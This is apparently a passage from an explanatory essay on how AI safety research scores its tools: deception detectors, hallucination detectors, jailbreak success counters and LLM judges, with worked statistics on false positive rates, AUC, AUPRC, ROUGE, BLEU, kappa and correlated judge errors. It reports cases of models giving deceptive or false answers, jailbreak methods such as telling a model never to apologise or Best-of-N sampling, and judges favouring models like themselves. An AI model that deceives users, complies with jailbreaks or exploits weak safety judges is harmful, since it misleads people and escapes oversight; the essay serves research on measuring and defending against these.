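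Zhang and colleagues do the opposite, measuring recall per run and false positives per turn. Their runs average 16 turns, so a 1% false positive rate per turn would mean a false alarm in about 15% of harmless runs if false alarms were independent. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower that share, but a reader cannot treat 1% as the chance that an honest agent is flagged during a task.

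### Who decides what counts as deceptive?

All of these scores are calculated as if the labels were correct. Doctors can check a radiologist's verdict on a scan against later tests, but researchers have no comparable check on whether a model meant to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label. Their paper is mainly about strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. Three things can make a transcript look like strategic deception when it may be something else.

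A false answer may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be responding to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything. A false answer may also be role-play. In one honesty test, the prompt casts the model as an agent guarding secret documents after a security breach, and the President asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but surrounded its answer with descriptions of its rigid posture and steady voice, as in a novel. Under the test's rules, the reply would count as dishonest, though the model may have been writing fiction. A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They therefore think its statements about its identity may have been sincere.

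One way around the problem is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues do this, mostly with statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript. Smith and colleagues consider the approach promising, but note that researchers must still establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts. Zhang and colleagues instead label any report that materially misleads the user, regardless of intent. An AUC for detecting statements the model believes to be false cannot be compared directly with one for detecting misleading reports, even if both are 0.98.

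Wrong labels matter most at low false positive rates. If 1% of the cases labelled honest are deceptive, a perfect detector will appear to have a false positive rate of 1%. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their training data are wrong, which is low for data of this kind. But a test set with the same error rate among its harmless cases could not confirm a false positive rate of 0.1%. Other data may be much worse. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check one published set of lies told under pressure, and it disagreed with 34% of the "lying" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones, though the checker may be wrong in some of these cases. Tests of detectors for models' false statements have a related problem when the labels come from ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer.

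### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Privacy researchers dealt with a similar scoring problem several years earlier. A membership inference attack is an attempt to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) complained that published attacks had high, unreported false alarm rates, even though most records are not in the training data.

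In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) proposed reporting recall at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They examined a simple attack that guesses a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. The attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced test, but its recall was zero at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They also describe an imaginary attack that identifies 0.1% of training records with certainty and guesses about every other record. Its AUC would be about 0.51, even though it would completely expose some people. AUC can therefore understate an attack's strength as well as overstate it. By 2023, *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* described a growing consensus in favour of reporting recall at low false positive rates.

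Carlini and colleagues preferred this measure to precision because it doesn't depend on the base rate, which is often unknown. They also recommended plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which stretch out the low false positive rates that an ordinary plot squeezes against its left edge.

Safety researchers who borrow this measure need high recall as well as a low false positive rate. An attack on privacy succeeds if it reliably exposes a few people, but a misuse detector that reliably catches only 0.1% of attacks is nearly useless. The right false positive rate also depends on what happens after an alarm. Kramár and colleagues found that they could reduce errors by using the probe alone for clear cases and passing about 8% of requests to a language model. If a detector only has to select cases for an inexpensive second check, a false positive rate of 10% may be acceptable, and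 at that rate Detector B catches everything while A misses 9%.

Verifying a low false positive rate also takes many harmless cases. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* of them, a researcher can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below about 3/*n*. Confirming the 0.0095% rate from the earlier example would take about 32,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports false positive rates at fixed recall levels from 60% to 99%. When the detector's training data differed from the data it had to judge, the false positive rate could rise to impractical levels.

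### Partial AUC and AUPRC

Partial AUC measures the area under the ROC curve from zero up to a chosen false positive rate. Dividing the area by that rate gives the average recall across that range. This avoids relying on a single threshold, although someone still has to choose the maximum false positive rate.

AUPRC replaces the false positive rate with precision, so it depends on the base rate. The alternatives give very different verdicts on Detectors A and B:

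| Score | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Average recall up to a 1% false positive rate | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| AUPRC, half of cases bad | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| AUPRC, 1 case in 10,000 bad | 0.90 | 0.001 |

On a balanced test set, B's AUPRC is almost as high as A's. The metric reveals B's weakness only if the researcher uses a realistic base rate, either by testing on enough harmless cases or by adjusting the calculation.

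Many researchers believe that AUPRC is simply the better score for rare events. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that this is wrong as a general rule. For a threshold *t* set at the score of a randomly chosen bad case, they prove that:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(*t*)

AUPRC = 1 − (share of harmless cases) × average of [FPR(*t*) / share of all cases scoring above *t*]

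Here FPR is the false positive rate. The only difference between the formulas that depends on the detector is the division in the second. Few cases score above a high threshold, so the division gives false positives there more weight. If a harmless case scores just above a bad one, correcting their order raises AUC by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but it raises AUPRC more when the pair is near the top.

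AUPRC suits a team that can read only the highest-scoring cases, where mistakes waste the team's time, because it gives those mistakes the most weight. If a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, the bad cases with low scores matter more, and AUPRC gives them the least weight, however rare misbehaviour is.

AUPRC can also favour groups in which bad cases are more common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly chose whichever change to the scores most improved the overall AUPRC. Performance became better on the first group than on the second, and in one version of the experiment the AUC for the second group fell. Choosing by overall AUC improved performance on both groups. On four real datasets, the results were mixed when the groups had similar base rates and clearer when the rates were further apart. The same could happen with a detector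 for several kinds of misuse. If requests for hacking help are common and requests for help with biological weapons are very rare, a developer who selects detectors by AUPRC may get one that improves mainly at detecting hacking requests.

### When plain AUC is the right score

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC for comparing models when nobody has a particular use in mind, because there is then no reason to value correcting one ranking mistake over another. AUC can also be compared across test sets with different base rates, whereas precision and AUPRC change with the base rate even if the detector ranks cases equally well.

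Some research questions concern a model's internal workings and don't involve raising an alarm. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) examines how well different representations of a model's activations separate truthful statements from several types of lie. It uses AUC as its main score to measure this separation without choosing a threshold. The paper also states that lie detectors in real use need strict limits on false positives, and leaves those measurements to later work. Even in this kind of research, AUC can mislead if the target is rare and the question is how precisely a label fits, as it did with neuron descriptions that were far too broad.

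## What do BLEU and ROUGE measure when the question is whether an answer is true?

BLEU and ROUGE measure how much of an answer's wording matches a reference text, so a false answer that shares the reference's wording can score higher than a true answer phrased differently. Researchers who test detectors of false answers have often used ROUGE to label which answers are false, then calculated AUC from those labels. ROUGE's mistakes and many detectors' scores both depend on the length of the answer, so the resulting AUC can be far too high. Safety researchers who count refusals by searching for set phrases face a similar problem.

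### BLEU and whole translation systems

Human evaluations of machine translation can take weeks or months. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed a faster substitute, *BLEU*, which compares a program's output with professional translations. BLEU starts from precision, the share of the output's n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) that also occur in a reference translation. But a bad translation can have high precision. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat", the output "the the the the the the the" has a single-word precision of 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count for each n-gram at the largest number of times it occurs in any one reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

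A very short output can still have high precision, so BLEU includes a brevity penalty, BP. The penalty is 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where *c* is the length of the output and *r* is the length of the reference. The standard score combines the clipped precisions for runs of one to four words:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Papineni and colleagues calculated all of these quantities over a whole set of test sentences. They wrote that BLEU needs to match human judgement only on average over such a set, and that scores for single sentences will often differ from human judgement. Even a human translator scored only 0.35 against four reference translations and 0.26 against two.

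*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgements from 34 papers. The evidence supported using BLEU to compare translation systems during development, but not to evaluate individual texts or other kinds of text generation, or to provide the main evidence that a new method works. Even for news translation between English and German, the correlations in a series of yearly evaluations ranged from −0.43 to 0.90. Judging whether a single answer is true is very different from comparing translation systems, the use that the evidence supports.

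BLEU's formula also fails on short answers. A three-word answer contains no run of four words, and if any of the four precisions is zero, the score is zero. Papineni and colleagues expected this to be extremely rare because they pooled the counts over many sentences. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that widely used code returns zero whenever the answer or the reference has fewer than four words, so the answer "Canberra" would score zero even when the reference is also "Canberra".

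### ROUGE-L and the length of an answer

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced a family of scores for comparing computer-written summaries with human ones. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has *L* words, the reference has *m* and the output has *n*, then:

Recall = L/m

Precision = L/n

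F1 = 2L/(m + n)

Lin showed that ROUGE-L takes account of word order by scoring two sentences against the reference "police killed the gunman". The sentence "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5 even though it reverses who killed whom.

In the summarisation evaluations that Lin describes, ROUGE-L counted only recall, so extra words did not lower the score. The summaries had target lengths, such as 100 words, which limited the benefit of padding. Researchers who test detectors of false answers have mostly used F1 instead, which falls as the answer gets longer.

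These detectors look for hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a language model. To test one, researchers need to know which answers are false. A common shortcut is to label an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L F1 against a reference answer is below a cut-off such as 0.3. The last two examples below come from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of what this shortcut does to the results:

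| Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L F1 | Label at 0.3 | Actually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | The capital of Australia is Canberra | 0.29 | Hallucination | True |
| the city of Canberra | the city of Sydney | 0.75 | Correct | False |
| Relief (shown on a topographic map) | Elevation | 0 | Hallucination | True |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | Correct | False |

If the reference is one word and an answer of *n* words contains it once, F1 is 2/(*n* + 1). An answer of six or more words therefore scores at most 2/7 and counts as a hallucination, whatever the other words are. Some studies use a cut-off of 0.5, under which any such answer of four or more words counts as a hallucination.

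### Hallucination detectors under two sets of labels

*The Illusion of Progress* tested detectors on answers from two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The questions came from NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD. The researchers labelled every answer twice, once using ROUGE-L with the 0.3 cut-off and once using GPT-4o mini as an LLM judge, and calculated each detector's AUC under both sets of labels.

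The detectors included perplexity, which is high when a model gave low probability to the words it wrote, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times. EigenScore and eRank measure how spread out the model's internal representations are. The researchers also tried the length of the answer by itself. For Mistral on NQ-Open, with no example answers in the prompt, the AUCs were:

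| Detector | ROUGE labels | LLM judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

With ROUGE labels, counting words beats every other detector in the study. Switching to the judge's labels moves semantic entropy from last place in this table to first.

Perplexity's AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% fall, which is the difference divided by the lower value. Relative to the original value, the fall is 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because chance alone would give an AUC of 0.5. Perplexity's margin above chance fell by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

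AUC fell most for Mistral. For Llama on TriviaQA, it rose under the judge's labels, from 0.733 to 0.789 for perplexity and from 0.769 to 0.832 for semantic entropy. The two sets of labels also agreed more when the prompt included five sample questions with short answers, probably because the model's answers then had the same format as the references. Llama's average AUC for perplexity was 0.78 under both sets.

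### What the human check showed

To find out which labels to trust, the researchers had three people judge each of 200 Mistral answers to NQ-Open questions. Against the human verdicts, ROUGE had a precision of 0.40 for hallucinations and an agreement score of 0.14. The LLM judge had a precision of 0.74 and an agreement score of 0.72. Both had a recall of 0.96.

The paper's discussion describes ROUGE as precise but prone to missing hallucinations, which contradicts its own results table and abstract. The underlying counts settle the matter. If "agreement" means Cohen's kappa, only one set of counts for 200 answers reproduces the published figures:

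| | Hallucinations flagged (of 70) | Correct answers wrongly flagged (of 130) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 67 | 100 |
| LLM judge | 67 | 24 |

ROUGE missed almost nothing, but it flagged most of the correct answers too.

These numbers overstate ROUGE's error rate on ordinary answers because the researchers chose the 200 answers to represent cases where ROUGE and the judge conflict. The two scorers must have agreed on some of them, since both caught 67 of the 70 hallucinations, although an appendix describes the whole sample as conflicting cases.

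The full dataset shows the same tendency. Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open was 7.8% according to ROUGE labels and 39.0% according to the judge's labels. The judge's labels may contain errors, but those are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

### How bad labels corrupt a sound metric

If some labels are wrong, some of the pairs that AUC compares contain two correct answers or two hallucinations, and in others the correct answer and the hallucination have swapped labels. AUC then measures how well the detector predicts the labels rather than actual hallucinations.

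Random errors do limited damage. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derived the effect of label errors that have nothing to do with the detector's score. Their result simplifies to:

Measured AUC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUC − 0.5)

Here *a* is the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and *b* is the share of answers labelled hallucinations that really are. If both are 0.9, a true AUC of 0.85 becomes 0.78 and a true AUC of 0.75 becomes 0.70. Every detector's AUC moves towards 0.5, but the ranking of detectors stays the same.

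ROUGE's errors cannot have been random for Mistral on NQ-Open. ROUGE labeled 92.2% of the answers as hallucinations, while the judge labeled 61.0%. If the judge's total is about right, *b* is at most 0.66, and even a perfect detector could score no more than 0.83 if ROUGE's errors were random. All five detectors in the AUC table scored higher, so their scores must be related to ROUGE's errors.

Answer length affects both ROUGE labels and detector scores. In a hypothetical test, every reference is one word and every answer contains it, so every answer is true. ROUGE with a 0.3 cut-off still labels all answers of six or more words as hallucinations. A detector that only counts words would then have an AUC of 1, even though no answer is a hallucination. Among real detectors, EigenScore had a correlation with answer length of 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. In another experiment, repeating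 sentences in Mistral's answers added no information, but the AUC on NQ-Open under ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 as the repetition increased.

Santilli and colleagues found the same interaction across four models, four datasets and seven ways of scoring answers. They point out that length is only one possible link. Rare words, for example, could make a model less certain and reduce overlap with the reference.

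Researchers who are free to choose a scorer can also make a method look better than it is, even unintentionally. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked for the scorer and settings that most favoured each detector. A detector that uses only the probability of the model's least likely token ranked in the top three 12.5% of the time under their reference scoring, and 50% of the time under the most favourable choice. They recommend averaging results over several LLM judges and prompts, and adding tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the answer exactly.

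### Is length a real sign of a false answer?

Length was still somewhat useful under the judge's labels. With sample answers in the prompt, Mistral's average answer length had an AUC of 0.713, against 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for perplexity. For Llama, the variation in length between repeated answers had an AUC of 0.751, slightly above EigenScore's 0.747 but below semantic entropy's 0.773. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that models elaborate when they are wrong and one error leads to others.

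Santilli and colleagues, by contrast, found that answer length did well under word-overlap scores but came last under LLM judges. Their prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which probably left less variation in length for a detector to use. Length may therefore be a real clue for some models and prompts. If a detector can't beat a word count, there is no evidence that it measures anything more, so researchers should report the word count's results beside the detector's.

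### BERTScore and other replacements

BERTScore is an attempt to compare meanings instead of words. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how the token is used in context. BERTScore matches each token with the most similar one in the other text and calculates precision, recall and F1 from those similarities. This helps with synonyms, but "Canberra" and "Sydney" are also used in similar ways, so a false answer can still score high.

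*The Illusion of Progress* measured how well several scores predicted the judge's labels, averaged over the three question sets with no examples in the prompt:

| Score | AUC, Llama | AUC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| BERTScore | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| BLEU | 0.62 | 0.68 |

Both alternatives did worse than ROUGE. BLEU caught at least 98% of the hallucinations, but its precision was only 0.54 for Llama and 0.57 for Mistral, so it must also have flagged most of the correct answers. Standard code gives very short texts a BLEU score of zero, which may be part of the reason.

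Going back to recall avoids penalizing correct answers for extra words. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a ROUGE-L recall of 1 against "Canberra", while "the city of Sydney" has a recall of 0.75 against "the city of Canberra", so requiring a recall of 1 accepts the first answer and rejects the second. Santilli and colleagues compared scorers with human labels for 450 answers and found that this rule agreed with the labels better than any scorer except the LLM judges. But a model can pass by listing several guesses, and the wrong answer "Sydney, not Canberra" would also pass.

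Some researchers now use LLM judges instead of ROUGE to label answers. *CHORD* (2026), a paper on a new detector, does so because of the errors in ROUGE labels, and separates "I don't know" from a false answer before assigning the final label. But changing the scorer doesn't settle what counts as a hallucination. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared seven LLM judges with ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a test of whether the reference implies the answer, and found that they made different kinds of error. Some scorers can penalise a correct answer for adding true details missing from a short reference. The paper recommends counting added information as a hallucination only if it is false or contradicts the reference.

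ROUGE-L is sometimes adequate. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), one of the researchers compared pairs of answers without seeing their scores, and ROUGE-L matched that researcher's preferences well enough for short answers. The check used only 50 pairs per dataset, and long answers were much harder to score by any method. This result fits the finding that ROUGE does less harm when answers and references have the same format.

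### Counting refusals by phrase

Safety researchers also use word matching to test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. A standard method counts a jailbreak as a success if the response contains no phrase from a list that includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". The list in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) also includes "Sorry", "As an" and "It is not".

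Keyword matching checks a response for words that often accompany refusals, without using a reference answer. A model that writes a phishing email beginning "Sorry to bother you" has complied, but the method counts the response as a refusal. It also counts some failed attacks as successful because the responses match no phrase on the list. *REFLECTOR* (2026) gives the examples of "I think it's illegal to do so" and a meaningless "####".

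*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a search for 30 listed phrases as its main measure for about 215,000 responses, because the search is free, instant and gives the same result every time. It also requires a successful response to have at least ten characters, which would exclude "####", and reports results from an LLM judge.

An attack can change a model's phrasing directly. If a prompt tells the model never to apologise, the success rate measured by phrase matching may rise even if the responses contain nothing harmful. As with length in hallucination tests, the method under test affects the scorer's mistakes. These mistakes can bias comparisons between attacks, whereas random errors would mostly add noise. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that success rates from phrase matching correlated poorly with human judgements,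 and that many attacks fail because they make the model produce irrelevant material, which a search for refusals cannot detect.

Better scorers assess the content. StrongREJECT, whose instructions appear in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), has a language model judge whether the response refuses, how convincing it is, and how specific it is. The instructions tell the grader to choose the higher score when unsure, which builds in some overestimation. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that StrongREJECT and JADES, which breaks the harmful request into smaller criteria, matched human judgments better than other scorers did. Changing only the scorer could change conclusions about which attacks worked.

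### When wording is the right thing to measure

Word overlap is more useful when a model is supposed to stay close to a given text. In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) studied a chatbot that had to present supplied arguments without adding any. They measured the share of the response's words that also appeared in the supplied arguments, a form of ROUGE precision, and treated a low share as a sign of an addition. This method detected real additions with an AUC of 0.84. Its AUC was 0.77 on artificial errors and fell to 0.68 when the researchers paraphrased the supplied arguments, while a trained language model scored 0.98 on the paraphrased cases. Overlap can therefore be a reasonable first check for a system that mostly copies its sources, but not for one that rewords them.

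Overlap scores are most clearly useful for detecting verbatim copying, such as when a model reproduces a passage from a book or a private document, because copying depends on the wording and not on whether the passage is true. ROUGE-L is still a poor choice for long texts because it allows gaps between matching words, and two unrelated pages of English share many words such as "the" and "of" in the same order. BLEU counts short runs of consecutive words, and counting long runs instead avoids most of these chance matches.

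## What does agreement between raters show when one of the raters is a model?

Agreement between a model and a person, or between two models, shows that they label things similarly. It doesn't show that the labels are right, because models often share mistakes with each other and may share some with people. An overall agreement score can also be high when a rater often mislabels the rare harmful cases. Low agreement is more informative, because if there is only one right answer, two raters who disagree can't both be right.

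LLM judges now do much of the scoring in safety research, and labels from one judge revealed ROUGE's errors in tests of hallucination detectors. To justify using a judge, researchers usually have people label a sample of the same outputs and then calculate an agreement statistic.

### Kappa and alpha

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for cases such as two clinicians sorting the same patients into diagnoses. Kappa compares the observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

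κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ is the agreement that would result if both raters assigned categories at random, using each category as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

Krippendorff's alpha, which Tomsett and colleagues applied to saliency scores, comes from content analysis, in which trained readers sort texts such as interview answers into categories. It compares the observed disagreement, Dₒ, with the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled:

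α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels. On an ordered scale, it can also count ratings of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

Both statistics were designed for people who sort items into a fixed list of categories without consulting each other, where each item has one right category. Under those conditions, agreement is good evidence that the labels are right, because people working independently have little reason to make the same mistake.

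### 97% agreement, twice

Suppose two raters label 1,000 outputs and disagree about 30 of them, with each rater calling 15 of the 30 harmful:

| | Both say harmful | Both say safe | Disagree | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is rare | 10 | 960 | 30 | 97% | 0.38 |
| Harm is common | 485 | 485 | 30 | 97% | 0.94 |

In the first case, each rater calls 25 outputs harmful, so chance agreement is already very high:

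Pₑ = 0.025² + 0.975² = 0.95125

κ = (0.97 − 0.95125) / (1 − 0.95125) = 0.38

In the second case, Pₑ is only 0.5. Alpha gives almost the same two results.

In a 1990 paper on medical research, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. In a companion paper, they recommended reporting agreement on positive and negative cases separately. The two raters' agreement is 98.5% on "safe" but only 40% on "harmful" when harm is rare, and 97% on both when harm is common.

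The low kappa is justified here. One rater calls 25 outputs harmful, and the other agrees on only 10 of them, which is easy to miss when raw agreement is 97%. But kappa is hard to compare between datasets because it depends on how common harmful outputs are. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag 1% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. Their kappa is 0.80 if half of the outputs are harmful and 0.42 if 1% are.

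This is why cut-offs for kappa are only conventions. Landis and Koch, who proposed the best-known scale in 1977, labeled values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" but admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff recommended an alpha of at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. Neither rule accounts for the base rate or how much each kind of error matters.

### A judge with a kappa of 0.81

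*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, includes a more detailed check than most. People labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts:

| | Judge says safe | Judge says unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People say safe | 271 | 43 |
| People say unsafe | 3 | 183 |

Raw agreement is 90.8% and kappa is 0.81. The judge catches 98% of the unsafe responses but also flags 14% of the safe ones, often because of their topic. If only 1% of responses were unsafe and those error rates stayed the same, about 93% of the responses it flagged would be safe, and kappa would fall to 0.11.

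*SARSteer* argues that because the judge overestimates risk, its results understate how much the method improves safety. That follows if the judge makes errors at the same rates with and without the method. But if the method replaces long discussions of a sensitive topic with short refusals, it may also remove the responses that cause false alarms, and the judge could then exaggerate the improvement. Reporting the judge's errors separately for the protected and unprotected models would settle this.

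Judges can do much worse on the outputs of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) attacked four open models with five methods and had people rate 6,642 of the responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), counting 3 or more as harmful. On data balanced between harmful and harmless responses, three of the four safety judges tested matched the human labels 51%, 54% and 59% of the time. Chance agreement on balanced labels is 50% however the judge behaves, so these accuracies correspond to kappas of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.18.

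These figures cover only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out most of the easy refusals. Human raters considered 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). The raters counted partial compliance, and even instructions that wouldn't work, as harmful, so the false alarms don't come from people setting a high bar for calling a response harmful.

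An attack can increase the number of false alarms. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts at the same request and selects the response that a judge scores as most harmful, which also selects for the judge's mistakes. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. That correction is incomplete because nobody labelled the responses that the judge, StrongREJECT, rated safe, so the number of successful attacks it missed is unknown.

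### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same text, so two models are not independent in the way two clinicians are meant to be. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

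Two models can choose the same wrong answer more often than chance because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, or because a mistake in the answer key marks good models wrong together. The reason may not matter when one model judges another, since a judge that would have made the same mistake is likely to mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. Grading this way overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader and understated that of stronger ones, because the grader couldn't credit correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

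Kappa can't separate shared mistakes from shared knowledge. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent. They agree on about 81% of the questions, and their kappa is about 0.75. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore changed the definition of chance. If the models' accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and each question has *m* options, the expected agreement is:

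Pₑ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

With this baseline, the two independent models score 0, and a positive score means that their answers overlap more than their accuracies explain. The full measure, CAPA, also uses the probability each model gives each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84, and after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy, the correlations for individual judges were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its relative Qwen2.5-7B 71% and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Using a judge from outside the group under test therefore doesn't remove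 the bias. Across 130 models, errors became more alike as accuracy rose. The similarity measurements all come from multiple-choice questions, and the researchers say they have not shown that similarity causes the higher scores.

Adding judges helps less than it seems to. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, they are worth about this many independent judges:

Effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

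*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A unanimous verdict is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the safety judges were nearly unanimous about some types of harmful request but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

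Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

False agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two raters have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.5% of items. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for models' written answers, both will be wrong on about 2.1% of items, four times as many. The study tested 15 open models on five sets of true and false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false.

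Choosing models from different families, a common precaution, did little to reduce false agreement here. With one type of probe on the models' activations, it reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as whether the models came from different families.

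Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no human labels. A researcher asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. It is also hard to apply to judgements about harm, many of which have no clean opposite.

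### Asking the same model again

Some researchers run one model judge several times and report the agreement between runs. If the judge always gives the same output for the same input, kappa is 1 even if every label is wrong. Adding randomness makes the runs differ, but they still aren't separate raters because they all come from the same trained model. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the prompt or the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, did not fix the lack of variety in a model's outputs.

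Repeated runs are still worth doing to test reliability. If a judge changes its verdict on a third of the items from one run to the next, its single verdicts are not reliable. Taking the majority verdict across many runs reduces this noise but leaves any consistent bias in place.

### When people disagree about harm

An agreement score also assumes that each item has one right label, which is doubtful for many questions about harm. DICES-350 is a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety by people from a range of backgrounds. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.20 among these raters. Carelessness or vague instructions could produce this low figure, but so could real differences in what people consider unsafe. Alpha counts all three as error. A majority vote gives each conversation a single label, but a judge that matches this label could regularly contradict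 a minority of the raters.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the form of the question can also hide what raters think. Suppose 40% of people call a comment toxic and 60% call it not toxic. The 60% may be sure, or they may think either answer is reasonable and have picked "not toxic" because they had to choose. In the second case, everyone would accept "toxic" as a reasonable label. The recorded votes are the same in both cases, so no statistic calculated from them can distinguish the two. The paper recommends letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for when to use it.

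To see whether this affects the choice of judge, Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the highest agreement with the majority label. But when the researchers assumed that 30% of the people who had answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", Sonnet made the same allow-or-block decision as the human raters on only 55% of comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. The paper's headline finding, that standard methods can select a judge that performs 34% worse, comes from this comparison.

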